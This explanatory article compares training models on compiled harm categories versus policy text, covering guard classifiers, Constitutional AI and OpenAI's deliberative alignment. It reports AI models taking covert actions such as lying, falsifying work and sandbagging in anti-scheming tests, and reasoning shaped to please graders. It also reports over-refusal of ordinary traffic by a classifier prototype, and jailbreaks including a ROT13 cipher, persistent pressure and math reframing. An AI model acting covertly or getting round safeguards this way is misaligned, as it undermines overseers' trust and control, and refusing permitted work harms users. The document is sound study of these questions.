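# Training AI models on policy text or on fixed harm categories

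## How a written policy reaches a model

Companies that build large language models, the AI systems behind products such as ChatGPT and Claude, write rules in ordinary language about what people may do with the models and how the models should behave. A written rule has no effect on a model until the developer applies it, and developers have done this in two broad ways. One way is to sort the rules into a fixed list of harm categories, such as "privacy" or "self-harm", and train on examples labeled with those categories. The other is to give the model the policy text itself, either during training or when the model is used. The choice affects how fast a developer can change a rule, whether anyone can later tell which rule a decision was based on, and what goes wrong when a rule is ambiguous.

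### Usage policies and specifications

A usage policy sets terms for customers. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* applies to anyone who submits inputs to the company's products, from a person using the Claude app to a business that builds Claude into its own software. It mostly lists prohibitions, under headings such as weapons, privacy and fraud. A team at Anthropic monitors for violations and can warn a user, restrict the account or close it.

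A specification is a developer's own policy text for its models. OpenAI calls its specification the Model Spec, and Anthropic calls its own a constitution. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes the Model Spec as "an interface, not an implementation", meaning that it sets out the behaviour OpenAI wants but not the training methods. OpenAI writes it mainly for human readers. Anthropic writes *Claude's Constitution* primarily for the model, which makes sense because Anthropic also uses it as training material.

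Both kinds of document consist of clauses, which are separately applicable rules with their own conditions and exceptions. A clause's meaning often depends mostly on its conditions. Anthropic prohibits exploiting vulnerabilities in a computer system "without authorization of the system owner". It also prohibits tracking people without their consent, but exempts cases such as fraud screening that an account holder has agreed to. Without these qualifiers, ordinary security testing and a bank's routine check on a card payment would be violations.

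What a clause requires in a given conversation can also depend on another clause several pages away. OpenAI gives every rule and instruction an authority level so that a model can choose between two that conflict. Neither users nor developers can override a hard rule, such as the one against helping to make a bomb, but users can override a default. For example, a user who asks the model to roast them should generally get the roast, because the rule discouraging abuse ranks below the user's request.

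### Four terms from training

Developers usually start from a model that has already learned to continue text, then shape its behaviour with further training. In supervised fine-tuning, the developer collects prompts paired with the answers it wants and adjusts the model to make those answers more likely. If the examples leave out the reason for an answer, the model has to infer the reason from the pattern or imitate the answer without it.

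In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers and training makes the better ones more frequent. People cannot score millions of answers, so developers train a second model, called a reward model, to score them. The reward model learns from a smaller set of judgments, often choices between two answers to the same prompt.

A safety classifier, also called a guard model, is a separate model that checks whether a message, an answer or an action breaks a policy. It does not change the main model. A product that uses it can block what the classifier flags or pass it to a person.

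The chain of thought is the reasoning text that a model writes before its answer. Developers can train on this text as well as on the answer. They can also read it to see how the model reached a decision, though it may be an incomplete account of what produced that decision.

### One clause, four routes

Suppose that a furniture shop puts a model to work as a customer-service agent. The shop is the operator, the business that deploys a model in a product and sets rules for it. The agent can act through tools: it can look up orders, send emails and issue refunds. The shop's policy text includes this clause:

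> Do not share a customer's personal data with third parties unless the customer has asked for it.

The policy also requires the agent to answer enquiries from delivery and repair firms on the same day. It gives the rules on customer data priority over the rules on speed of service.

The shop's agent receives two messages. In one, a repair firm due to visit a customer, Mrs Lind, asks for her phone number, and nothing on file shows that she wanted the shop to share it. In the other, Mrs Lind asks the shop to send the firm her number. The agent would send the same email to the same address in both cases, but the clause allows it only in the second.

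#### Turning the clause into labels

Someone, perhaps a vendor of safety tools, can compile the policy: turn the text into harm categories and labelled examples, after which the model in training never receives the text. The list of categories is a taxonomy, and it usually has layers, with "privacy" at the top and narrower headings beneath. An entry in the training pool, the collection of examples from which the safety training draws, might look like this:

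> Content: an email giving Mrs Lind's phone number to the repair firm. Category: privacy violation.

A developer can train a safety classifier directly on such entries. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) explains that a traditional classifier of this kind has to infer the policy from what the unsafe examples have in common and how they differ from the safe ones. To train the agent itself, the developer can pair messages in the "privacy" category with refusals and fine-tune it on the pairs.

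First, the words "privacy violation" leave out the exception. The email that Mrs Lind requested matches the entry above on every point the entry records. A careful compiler can add the permitted email, labeled "safe", together with her request, and a classifier trained on enough such pairs may learn that the request makes the difference. So compiling can preserve the exception, but only as a pattern across examples, and only if the compiler thought to include them.

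The label also drops the condition that the recipient be a third party. The clause allows the agent to read Mrs Lind's number back to her or pass it to a colleague in the warehouse, since neither is a third party. The label covers a whole topic, including both of these harmless acts. An agent that learns to avoid the topic will over-refuse, which means it will decline requests that the policy allows.

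Precedence over other rules is the hardest of these to keep, because the policy states it in a separate sentence from the clause. If the taxonomy also has a category for late replies, the agent can get a "privacy violation" label for answering the repair firm's enquiry and a "late reply" label for not answering it, and the labels don't show which rule takes precedence.

#### Showing the clause to a grader

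The developer can instead keep the text intact and give it to a grader, a person or model that judges answers against it. The model in training then receives only the grader's labels or scores. Anthropic's original Constitutional AI method works this way. In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) wrote 16 short principles about harmlessness for each of the method's two stages and had a model apply them.

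In the first stage, a model that already follows instructions answers a prompt designed to provoke a harmful reply. The researchers then draw one principle at random and ask the model to criticise its answer according to that principle and rewrite it. They repeat this four times per prompt, with a fresh draw each time. They then fine-tune a pretrained model on the prompts and the rewritten answers, without the critiques or principles.

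In the second stage, a feedback model replaces the human judges of harmlessness. The model from the first stage writes two answers to a prompt, and the feedback model receives the conversation, one principle and the two answers, labelled (A) and (B). Bai and colleagues took the probabilities that the feedback model gave to the two letters and rescaled them to add up to one. For example, probabilities of 0.08 for (A) and 0.72 for (B) would become training targets of 0.1 and 0.9. They mixed 182,831 of these comparisons with 135,296 human comparisons about helpfulness, trained a reward model (which they call a preference model) on the mixture, and ran reinforcement learning against its scores. In a variant, the feedback model writes out a chain of thought before choosing. This tends to push its probabilities close to 0 or 1, so the researchers clamped them to between 40 and 60 percent.

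Applied to the furniture shop, the second stage would split the material in two:

The grader receives the repair firm's message, the clause, and two options, which are (A) an email with Mrs Lind's number and (B) a reply that the shop will check with her first. The training example contains the message, the two options, and the targets, 0.1 for (A) and 0.9 for (B).

This method can preserve the exception better than a bare category does. When the message comes from Mrs Lind, the same grader with the same clause should prefer the email. But only the grader reads the words "unless the customer has asked for it", and the agent has to infer them from numbers. OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) makes the same distinction about Constitutional AI, which uses its written principles to generate training labels but does not show them to the model in training.

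The 2022 method may also be limited evidence about detailed rules, because its principles were broad. One of them has the feedback model choose what a "wise, ethical, polite and friendly person" would more likely say, which is much less specific than a clause with a named recipient and an exception.

#### Teaching the clause to the model

A developer can also make the text part of what the model learns. Deliberative alignment, OpenAI's method of teaching a reasoning model the text of its safety specifications and training it to reason over them before answering, is the best-known case. For the shop's clause, a training example would have three parts:

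The prompt is the repair firm's message, with no policy attached. In its chain of thought, the model reasons that the firm is a third party and wants a customer's number, which the rule allows only if she has asked. There is no request from her on file, and customer data takes priority over same-day replies. The model answers that the shop will check with Mrs Lind and reply once she agrees.

Here the exception and the order of precedence are both written out, and training rewards the model for recalling them when no policy is in its prompt. However, the model learns only the version of the text used in training. An operator that rents access to a model, such as a furniture shop, seldom trains it, so this method suits a developer's own specification far better than an operator's house rules.

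#### Supplying the clause at the moment of use

The last possibility needs no training on the clause at all. The operator puts the policy text into the model's input each time, as a runtime policy, and relies on the model's general ability to follow written instructions. For the shop the input would be:

> The shop's full policy; the repair firm's message; the order record for Mrs Lind; a list of the tools available.

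The agent can receive this text itself, or a second model can use it to check the agent's work. The second model is a policy-conditioned classifier, which is a safety classifier that receives the policy text together with the content it must judge. One example is OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, which developers can download and run with their own policies. A checker for the shop would need the trajectory, the recorded sequence of the agent's messages, tool calls and results, as well as the outgoing email. Any request from Mrs Lind would be in the earlier conversation, so without it the classifier could not tell whether the exception applies, even with the exact clause.

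### Real systems mix the routes

No large developer relies on only one of these methods. OpenAI trains its reasoning models on the text of its safety policies, and during reinforcement learning it also uses a reward model that has access to those policies. Once the models are in use, it runs further checks in domains such as biology and self-harm. Small, fast classifiers trained on labels first pick out relevant content, and a reasoning model then reviews that content against the policy.

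When Anthropic published a new constitution for Claude in January 2026, it traced its approach back to Constitutional AI, which it had used on Claude since 2023, and described wider uses for the document. Claude now generates training data that helps later models learn and understand the constitution, as well as example responses and rankings of possible responses. The rankings continue the grader's role from the original 2022 paper. Because of the wider uses, recent descriptions of "Constitutional AI" may refer to something broader than that paper's method.

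Finished products often combine these routes, which makes it hard to tell which one caused a given behaviour. If a model handles the phone-number case well, its designers may have taught it the clause, the reward model may have favoured cautious answers, or a classifier may have blocked the email. Experiments that change only the route can separate these explanations, but they usually use smaller models and simpler rules.

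### What the evidence has to settle

Policies change frequently, often without altering what they allow. Anthropic's *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026) was published on October 8 and took effect on November 12. Most of its changes clarify existing rules. Anthropic had already banned networks of fake accounts and fabricated news sites, but the restrictions were spread across sections on elections, fraud, privacy and disinformation. The update gathers them into one new section. A classifier whose categories followed the old headings would no longer match the policy's structure, even though the same conduct is banned. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* describes how OpenAI reorganised its specification around five underlying values in the same month.

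If the furniture shop's manager deletes "unless the customer has asked for it", the agent should stop sending Mrs Lind's number even at her own request. The routes differ in how soon that happens and how much work it takes. With a runtime policy, the manager edits a sentence. The other routes need new labels, new grading or new training examples, and then more training. The model may still not follow the edited sentence, since it may have learned a different rule earlier and keep to it.

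Traceability is the ability to say which clause a training example or a model's decision rests on. OpenAI uses something close to it as a measure of success for the Model Spec, saying that people should be able to "point to text when behavior surprises them". Suppose the agent refuses a proper request from Mrs Lind. With a category label, the manager can trace the refusal only to "privacy", which may cover a dozen clauses. A grader's records could show which clause it applied to each comparison, but a reward model combines many thousands of comparisons into one score. A chain of thought may quote the clause, but someone still has to check whether that clause caused the refusal.

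A rule can also have interpretive ambiguity, meaning that competent readers apply it to the same case with different results. The shop's clause has plenty of this ambiguity. For example, it is unclear whether the courier the shop hired to deliver the sofa is a third party, or whether Mrs Lind has asked the shop to share her number if she writes "please sort it out with the repair firm". When people compile the policy into labels, each labeller answers such questions, and the answers are not recorded separately. When the model receives the text instead, it has to answer them itself and may do so differently from one conversation to the next. OpenAI lists such ambiguities among the usual reasons for revising the Model Spec, and it adds worked examples near difficult boundaries to reduce them. Only experiments can show how much such additions help, and whether a model given the full text applies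 an unclear clause more consistently than one that learned from labels.

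## Fixed harm categories: what published datasets and classifiers show

Sorting a policy into categories is the oldest and best documented of these approaches. Developers have published taxonomies, counts of training examples for each category, and scores on shared tests. These publications show in detail how a team turns a written rule into a classifier that answers "safe" or "unsafe". They are weaker evidence of what the classifier learned from the categories, because developers seldom train a second model on the same examples without the categories for comparison.

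### Where the common lists came from

In 2022 a team at OpenAI described the classifier behind the company's moderation service, which looked for sexual content, hate, violence, self-harm and harassment. The team also released a labelled test set that researchers still use. In December 2023 Meta released Llama Guard, a general language model fine-tuned to read a message or an answer alongside a list of six categories, reply "safe" or "unsafe", and name any category involved. Meta suggested that users could edit the list in the prompt, but a table of classifiers in *TRACE* (2026), a safety benchmark, lists every version of Llama Guard up to 2025 as not supporting user-defined categories.

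MLCommons, an AI benchmarking consortium, published a list of 13 hazards in 2024 so that testers could score different companies' models under the same headings. Meta adopted the list for its later Llama Guard models and added a heading for the misuse of code-running tools. Other developers now commonly refer to the resulting codes, S1 to S14.

The training sets grew quickly over the same period. The first Llama Guard was trained on 13,997 examples, according to *TRACE*, and Alibaba's Qwen3Guard, released in 2025, was trained on 1.19 million.

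### From a policy to a labelled pool

The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025), from Alibaba's Qwen team, describes the process in unusual detail. The team began with nine categories: violence, non-violent illegal acts, sexual content, personally identifiable information, suicide and self-harm, unethical acts, politically sensitive topics, copyright violation, and jailbreaks, which are attempts to get a model to break its safety rules. The jailbreak category applies only to what users write.

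Each category has a definition of a sentence or two, and some definitions are much more precise than others. The personal information category covers "unauthorized sharing or disclosure" of details such as names and phone numbers. The word "unauthorized" could allow Mrs Lind's request to the furniture shop, but the definition does not say who can authorize what. "Unethical acts" ranges from insults and defamation to extremism, so an operator who sees only this label learns very little about which rule was at stake.

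The team then broke the policy into a finer taxonomy, collected a few seed prompts for each heading and had language models write more like them. It also generated pairs of safe and unsafe prompts with similar phrasing, such as questions about how to make a cake and how to make a bomb, to keep the classifier from reacting to surface wording. That pair teaches the classifier that the word "make" is harmless, but not which questions about explosives are safe, because the safe prompt is about a different subject.

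Models with safety training rarely write harmful answers, so the team took its unsafe answers from models without it. Several Qwen models then labelled the data by vote. For the level of risk, the team tuned the vote against a small set labelled by people, and the result reached an F1 score above 90 on that kind of human-labelled data. F1 combines into one score out of 100 the share of flagged items that are unsafe and the share of unsafe items that the classifier flags. For the category, the team used the most frequent answer.

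When the Qwen team balanced its training data, it found that doubling the share of safe examples made the classifier more permissive and moved some borderline cases from "unsafe" to "safe". The mix of training examples therefore works as a policy setting, although it appears in no policy document.

Besides "safe" and "unsafe", Qwen3Guard has a third level, "controversial", for content whose harmfulness depends on the context or the application. Few examples came with that label, so the team created more. It split the data in half and trained two models on one half, one with extra safe examples and one with extra unsafe examples. Both models then labelled the other half, and the team marked the items they disagreed on as controversial. (The Qwen3Guard report contradicts its own earlier finding about which mixture produces the stricter model, but the method only requires the two models to disagree.)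 The definition of "controversial" refers to differences between policies, while the labels record differences between two models trained on different proportions of safe and unsafe examples. These may often coincide, but the report gives no reason to expect that they always do.

Qwen3Guard's third level, "controversial", shows how much the standard tests differ. An operator can run the model in a strict mode, which treats controversial content as unsafe, or a loose mode, which treats it as safe. On ToxicChat, a test built from real chatbot conversations, the largest model scored 68.9 in strict mode and 82.8 in loose mode. On Aegis, a test from Nvidia, it scored 91.4 in strict mode and 76.0 in loose mode. The team's reported average of 90.0 uses the better mode for each test, but an operator has to choose one mode, and its own policy may match neither test.

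### HiveTraceGuard-Pro: categories that never reach the output

Developers can also use harm categories to build a classifier that doesn't output them. *HiveTraceGuard-Pro* (Oblakov, Sadiekh and Kokuykin, 2026) describes a small Russian and English classifier that answers only "safe" or "unsafe". The researchers used categories to balance the training data and to break down test results. Their report lists 14 harm categories with the number of training examples in each, from 7,621 for cybercrime to 31 for Nazi propaganda, and leaves one further category unnamed.

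The labels are sparse even for that purpose. Of 192,464 unsafe training examples, only 35,013 (18.2 percent) have one of the 14 categories. Most of the rest have no category, so the team did most of its balancing on the safe/unsafe label.

Oblakov and colleagues write that the taxonomy "encodes one deployment policy" and is not a claim about harm in general, and they call categories such as politics and religion normative. They advise operators with a different policy to relabel the data and tune the model again. The released model receives a short policy statement with every message, one line per category, but its standard interface discards any instructions an operator adds. Operators can edit the template itself, though the team warns that a changed policy would need new validation.

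The categories also translate poorly into the MLCommons codes. The researchers matched their 14 categories to those codes, and nine fell under just two of them. Drugs, financial crime, child labour, cybercrime and other non-violent crime all map at least partly to S2, while offensive language, religion, discrimination and Nazi propaganda all map to S10. None of the 14 is called privacy, and the closest wording, about illegal operations on personal data, is under cybercrime. A shop that wanted this classifier to protect Mrs Lind's phone number would have to test whether that wording covers an over-helpful email.

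The per-category results let a reader check whether the number of training examples in a category predicts how well the classifier handles it. The team scored it on 220 Russian requests per category, half of them harmful and half harmless requests on a neighbouring subject, such as drugs against pharmacology. These are some of the results:

| Category | Labelled training examples | F1 on requests | Harmless requests flagged |
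|---|---|---|---|
| Cybercrime | 7,621 | 89.1 | 10.9% |
| Offensive language | 6,981 | 99.1 | 1.8% |
| Weapons | 1,916 | 88.2 | 24.5% |
| Drugs | 1,805 | 98.1 | 0% |
| Politics | 404 | 92.0 | 10.0% |
| Nazi propaganda | 31 | 92.5 | 10.9% |
| Extremism | none | 94.0 | 12.7% |
| Military conflict | none | 87.5 | 14.5% |

The list of training categories and their example counts is a poor guide to where this classifier is strong. Extremism, which has no training category, scored higher than cybercrime, which has the most examples. The classifier probably learned a good deal about extremism from the many unsafe examples without a category, and the base model must already have learned something about it. The test set is small and influenced decisions during development, so the exact scores may be unreliable.

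### Starting from the policy document

Some pipelines turn the full text of a policy into labelled data. Kang, Chen and colleagues (2025) built the largest collection of this kind for testing classifiers, *POLY-GUARD*. (An unrelated multilingual classifier has the same name without the hyphen.) They wrote a software agent that gathered more than 150 policy documents in eight domains: social media, human resources, finance, law, education, code generation, cybersecurity and general regulation such as the EU's data-protection law. GPT-4o then extracted individual rules, grouped similar ones together and rewrote them under broader headings. This produced over 400 risk categories and over 1,000 rules.

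For each rule, the team prompted a model with weak safety training to write examples that break it. A second prompt turned each example into a safe counterpart on the same topic that complies with the rule. The team also recast the examples as statements, questions, instructions and whole conversations, producing more than 100,000 items. Because every unsafe example starts from a particular rule, a developer can see which rules a classifier fails on. However, the rules are GPT-4o's rewordings, so the examples also omit any condition that was lost when similar rules were merged.

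Kang and colleagues ran 19 classifiers on the collection and found that a general list of harms can fit a particular policy badly. Llama Guard 4 scored 83.5 on cybersecurity and 6.0 on the data-protection law. OpenAI's older text-moderation service scored zero on finance, law and code, presumably because it had no category for most of what those policies forbid. Newer versions of a classifier did not always do better. Llama Guard 2 scored 64.4 on data protection, and its successors scored lower, though they improved on social media. The labels come from the models that wrote the examples, so some apparent misses may be labeling errors, but those could hardly explain gaps this wide.

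Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers start from a constitution that the company wrote for them, which lists classes of permitted and forbidden content in ordinary language. This constitution is separate from the one Anthropic publishes for Claude and much narrower. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) gives examples from a constitution about chemical weapons, which permits explanations of high-school chemistry but forbids content about acquiring restricted chemicals.

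The researchers gave these rules to a version of Claude without harmlessness training, which wrote questions across all the classes and then both harmful and harmless answers to each question. Another model filtered out accidental refusals. The team varied the remaining texts by translating them, paraphrasing them and changing the surrounding instructions, and added harmless questions from outside contractors. It then fine-tuned two classifiers on this data. One reads what the user writes, and the other scores the model's answer as it appears, so the system can stop an answer partway through.

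Paid testers spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more attacking the early prototype, and none of their 113 reports got answers to all ten forbidden questions at even half the detail an unguarded model would give. But the prototype was impractical because it also refused about 44 percent of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai. To reduce refusals, Sharma and colleagues greatly expanded the list of permitted content, adjusted the thresholds at which the classifiers block, varied the training data more and switched to a smaller model. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that in an automated test with 10,000 adversarial prompts, 86 percent got through without the classifiers and 4.4 percent with them. Refusals of real traffic rose by only 0.38 percentage points, which was not statistically significant in a sample of 5,000 conversations, and running costs rose by 23.7 percent. Refusals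 rose more noticeably on chemistry questions, the harmless ones closest to the forbidden content. When Anthropic opened a demonstration to the public in February 2025, one participant found a single method that worked on all eight of its questions.

Several things changed between the two systems, including the constitution itself, so the drop in refusals cannot be attributed to the longer list of permitted content alone. Sharma and colleagues still consider such a list essential for limiting over-refusal. This part of the design offers the clearest lesson for other pipelines, because a taxonomy of harms alone does not record what a policy allows.

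*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a second generation that uses two checks. The first is a probe, a small classifier that takes very little compute and reads Claude's internal activations as it processes a conversation. Whatever the probe flags goes to a stronger check that takes more compute and judges the question and answer together. According to Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, this arrangement refused 0.05 percent of harmless queries in a month of use on Claude Sonnet 4.5 and would add about 1 percent to the cost of running Claude Opus 4.0.

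The probe was trained on the same synthetic texts, but with an earlier classifier's probabilities in place of the original yes-or-no labels. A blocked conversation is thus several steps away from the written constitution, because a model generated examples from the rules, a classifier was trained on the examples, and the probe was trained on that classifier's scores. Anyone can read the constitution to see what Anthropic intended to block, but someone would have to compare a refused conversation with the rules afterwards to learn which rule lay behind the refusal.

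*HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), from the company Astroware AI, applies the same idea to an openly released classifier. Its constitution has 46 policies, 17 of them for harmless content, and 2,940 subcategories, compared with roughly 9 to 14 categories in earlier open classifiers. For each harmful subcategory, the team generated matching harmless prompts that keep the topic and vocabulary and change only the intent, a boundary that Qwen's bomb-and-cake pair leaves out. The smaller of its two models, with 0.8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network), averaged an F1 of 90.9 over seven public tests while flagging 4.3 percent of harmless prompts. The team did not measure the separate effects of the fine subdivision, the pairs and the 1.26 million examples, so the result supports the recipe as a whole.

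### Categories for agents

The datasets and classifiers described so far cover single messages or short exchanges. An agent can do harm through a tool call in the middle of a task and then write a polite final reply, so a classifier for agents needs to judge the whole trajectory. *AgentDoG* (2026), from the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, builds a training pool for this purpose from a taxonomy with three dimensions: 8 sources of risk (such as a malicious user or a corrupted tool result), 14 failure modes (such as acting without confirmation), and 10 kinds of real-world harm.

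The pipeline draws one category from each dimension and sets in advance whether the agent will handle the risk safely. A planning model writes a task to match these choices, using a library of about 10,000 tools, and other models play the user, the agent and the tools. Automatic checks then discard trajectories with broken tool calls, gaps in the story or events that do not match their labels. About 52 percent pass, leaving a pool of over 100,000 trajectories.

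The separate dimensions fix a fault in flat lists, which treat "prompt injection" (a hidden instruction planted in something the agent reads) and "unauthorized access" as alternatives even though the first can cause the second. They also describe the furniture shop's problem fairly well. If the agent sends Mrs Lind's number to the repair firm without being asked, the trajectory would get "unauthorized information disclosure" as its failure mode and a privacy harm as its consequence. If the agent doesn't answer the firm's enquiry, "procedural deviation or inaction" would fit. But like the simpler labels, these don't show which of the shop's two rules takes priority.

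*ATBench* (2026), from the same team, uses the taxonomy for testing and gives each unsafe trajectory one main label per dimension. On an expanded version with 1,000 trajectories, classifiers built for chat did poorly. Qwen3Guard caught 0.4 percent of unsafe trajectories and Llama Guard 4 caught 30.9 percent. AgentDoG's 4-billion-parameter model caught 88.9 percent but also raised many false alarms. ATBench favours AgentDoG, since the same pipeline produced both, but AgentDoG also did far better than Qwen3Guard on R-Judge, a test from other researchers, with an F1 of 92.7 compared with 9.0.

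By May 2026, within months of introducing the taxonomy, the laboratory had concluded that its fixed categories could not describe the risks of newer agents such as OpenClaw, which keeps information between sessions, and OpenAI's coding agent Codex. *AgentDoG 1.5* (2026) keeps the three dimensions and adds categories beneath them, such as bypassing an approval step or making destructive changes to a user's files. The expanded set covers 15 risk sources, 21 failure modes and 11 harms. Because the three dimensions are unchanged, the team can compare results across settings, which a wholly new taxonomy would have prevented.

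The team then estimated how far training on each example would move the model toward correct judgments on a small set of target cases, and discarded most of the pool, keeping roughly the 1,000 best examples. A 4-billion-parameter model trained on these scored 74.3 on ATBench, against 71.1 for its predecessor. The new model also started from a newer base model and learned from written reasoning that GPT-5.4 supplied, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the smaller pool. Even so, the result makes a count like "100,000 trajectories" look like a poor measure of what a classifier has had the chance to learn.

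### What the counts are good for

Fixed categories help dataset makers find gaps. If a pool has 31 examples of Nazi propaganda and 7,621 of cybercrime, its makers can see the imbalance and decide whether to write more. Test results broken down by category can also expose a weakness that an average hides, as HiveTraceGuard-Pro's weapons figure does. A fixed set of questions also allows models that are fast and cheap to run. HiveTraceGuard-Pro has 0.6 billion parameters and outputs a single word. Its typical response time was 14.3 milliseconds, compared with 152.7 for the largest Qwen3Guard in the same run, and it trained in about five and a half hours on one graphics processor. Classifiers that read a policy for every decision have more text to process, and their accuracy and running costs need a separate comparison.

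Shared categories and shared tests also let outsiders compare many systems at once, as Oblakov and colleagues did with 35 classifiers. But test items leak into training data, which makes such comparisons less reliable. The team checked its own corpus and found that at least 21.3 percent of the prompts in one Nvidia test overlapped with it, even after they had tried to remove such overlaps. Removing the exact matches barely changed their model's score on that test, but few published results include such a check.

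Outsiders can learn much less about the labels. Most pools are private, including HiveTraceGuard-Pro's, so outsiders can see the headings and totals but not the examples. Oblakov and colleagues took their labels from thousands of earlier sources and have no figure for how often two people would agree on them. They cite agreement of 0.55 to 0.72 for WildGuard, whose makers did have people re-annotate data, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Agent trajectories appear to be no easier to label. When the AgentDoG team had four strong models judge 500 test trajectories as safe or unsafe, the models disagreed on 227, and people settled those cases.

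A pool of labelled examples can include the reasoning behind its labels. *RePolicy* (2026) describes more than 20,000 agent trajectories, each stored with the written policy that applies to it and an explanation of how that policy supports the verdict. In the shop example, the explanation could note that Mrs Lind's file contained no request to share her number. A reviewer who disagreed with the label could then say whether the mistake was in reading the file or in reading the rule.

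## Teaching the policy text in training: OpenAI's account of deliberative alignment

OpenAI's deliberative alignment trains a model to write its own explanation from memory before it answers, whereas the RePolicy team stored an explanation beside each label in its dataset. OpenAI published deliberative alignment in December 2024 and used it on its o-series, the first models it trained to write a long chain of thought before replying. Most of the evidence about the original method comes from OpenAI, which also wrote the policies and ran the tests.

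OpenAI attributes the failures of earlier safety training to two of its features. Models had to answer immediately, with no time to think through a borderline request, and they had to work out the rules from large numbers of labelled examples, which OpenAI compares to reverse engineering. Deliberative alignment changes both features, so it is hard to tell from the results which change helped.

### The training steps

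OpenAI starts with a reasoning model trained to be helpful without any safety data. OpenAI then collects prompts that raise safety questions and, for each one, puts the relevant text of its safety specification into the system prompt, the instructions a model receives before the user's message. The model writes a chain of thought that refers to these rules, and then an answer.

A reward model, which also receives the specification, scores the results, and OpenAI keeps those that score well. It then deletes the system prompt from each example, leaving the user's message, a chain of thought that cites the rules, and an answer. OpenAI fine-tunes the helpful model on these examples.

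In the next stage, reinforcement learning, the model answers prompts with no policy attached, and the same reward model, which still has access to the specification, scores the answers. Astral Codex Ten's blog post *Deliberative Alignment, And The Spec* points out that OpenAI selects among chains of thought during fine-tuning but avoids doing so during reinforcement learning. If training rewarded good-looking reasoning, the model could learn to write reasoning that scores well but has little to do with how it reaches its answers. The post compares this to a school that grades pupils' reflections on their homework and so gets the reflections teachers want.

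The method trains on policies written by people, but uses no human-written or human-labeled answers. According to the paper's introduction, reprinted in the Chinese-language commentary *LLMs之o3*, OpenAI wanted this because fewer people are qualified to label models' answers as the models improve. The method reserves human expertise for evaluation.

### Why OpenAI deletes the system prompt

Researchers call this technique context distillation. *Recontextualization Mitigates Specification Gaming* defines it as adding instructions to the prompt while generating data and removing them for training, so that the model internalises them.

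Removing the specification text from the prompt works because fine-tuning adjusts a model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, to make each word of the target text more probable given the words before it. The model generates its chain of thought and answer from the user's message and the specification together, but training then raises the probability of that chain of thought and answer given the message alone.

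Suppose a chain of thought contains the words "the policy allows a general overview but not working instructions". If the policy were still in the input, the model could copy those words from it, and training would change the model little. Without the policy, the user's message alone does not make those words likely. Training can make them likely only by changing the weights so that the model produces the rule in response to this kind of message.

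The model learns a clause only as far as the training examples use it, so a clause that no chain of thought mentions will have little effect on the model. If the reasoning in the examples often skips a condition, the trained model will probably skip it too. To learn the furniture shop's exception for customers who ask to share their number, the model would need examples in which a customer asks.

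### Categories as an index to the text

OpenAI's pipeline still depends on harm categories, although OpenAI presents the method as an alternative to learning from labels. Every safety prompt has a category label, which determines which version of the specification goes into the system prompt. OpenAI probably does this to limit the prompt's length. *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains* (2026), a replication on openly available models, notes that including a comprehensive policy makes the context long.

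In deliberative alignment, a prompt's category determines which part of the policy text the data generator uses. Unlike a label in a classifier's training data, it doesn't determine the answer, since two prompts labelled "privacy" can lead to opposite decisions under the same text. When people later use the model, nobody supplies a category, so the model has to recall the relevant rule on its own.

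Using harm categories to select policy text can still supply the wrong rules. *STAR-1* (2025), which adapts the method for open models, puts the question "How to write a deceptive email to steal banking details?" under privacy and personal data, though a rule about fraud would fit at least as well. If a pipeline supplies only the privacy text, the model will reason carefully from the wrong rules, and a reward model given the same text will have no basis for penalizing the mistake.

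Rules that connect two categories are also at risk, as they were with the furniture shop's labels. If the text for "privacy" left out the shop's rules on speed of service, examples drawn from it could teach the model to protect Mrs Lind's number but not what to do when privacy and speed conflict.

### The results from 2024

OpenAI compared o1, then its main reasoning model, with GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro. These models are now several generations old, so the results matter mainly as the original evidence for the method.

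The central chart plots models' scores on two public tests. StrongREJECT measures whether a model resists jailbreaks, and OpenAI used a strict version of the score that counts only the most effective tenth of the attacks on each prompt. XSTest measures over-refusal with harmless questions that sound alarming, such as how to kill a Python process. A model that refused everything would do well on the first test but fail the second. OpenAI found that o1 had a better combination of the two scores than the other models and came close to the maximum on many of the company's hardest internal tests.

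The comparison offers little evidence about why o1 did better, because the four models came from three companies and differed in their data, their size and how much they reasoned before answering. The blogger Zvi observes in *On Deliberative Alignment*, a response to the paper, that o1 did somewhat better when it had more computing power for its reasoning, which suggests that thinking time contributed.

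OpenAI also ran ablations, experiments that remove one part of a method to see what it contributes. It concluded that fine-tuning gives the model a strong initial tendency to reason about safety and that reinforcement learning refines that reasoning. These results support using both stages, but they do not establish that policy text works better than labels would, because the ablations compare parts of the same pipeline.

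OpenAI published a chain of thought from o1 as evidence that the model recalls its rules. A user asks for a payment method that the police cannot trace, for use on a pornographic website. The user writes the request in ROT13, a cipher that shifts each letter 13 places, and tells the model not to print the decoded message. The model decodes it, writes "Let's check the policy", and reasons that running such a site may be legal but hiding from the police suggests wrongdoing. It also identifies the cipher as an attempt to get around the policy, and refuses.

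Recalling a rule does not guarantee that the model will follow it. The Decoder's *OpenAI co-founder says new AI safety approach may apply to AGI* describes a case in which o1 pro rejected a request for an erotic story under its guidelines, then wrote the story after Pliny, a well-known jailbreaker, pushed further. A single case does not show how often this happens.

OpenAI also reported that the training generalised strongly to inputs unlike those it covered. An outside study, *Don’t Command, Cultivate* (2024), published a month before OpenAI's paper, tested o1 with complex jailbreaks and found it relatively safer but still vulnerable, especially when attackers rewrote a harmful request as a mathematical problem. Zvi adds that the attacks in OpenAI's tests were essentially designed against models without this training, so new attacks aimed at o1's reasoning could work better.

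*Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* describes a later project that applied the method to a different kind of rule. Researchers trained o3 and o4-mini on a specification against covert actions, such as lying, falsifying work or deliberately underperforming. In 26 tests unlike the training tasks, the models took covert actions much less often after this training, but did not stop entirely. Part of the improvement probably came from the models recognising that they were being tested, and later training for capability eroded this gain.

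### How much of the method was new

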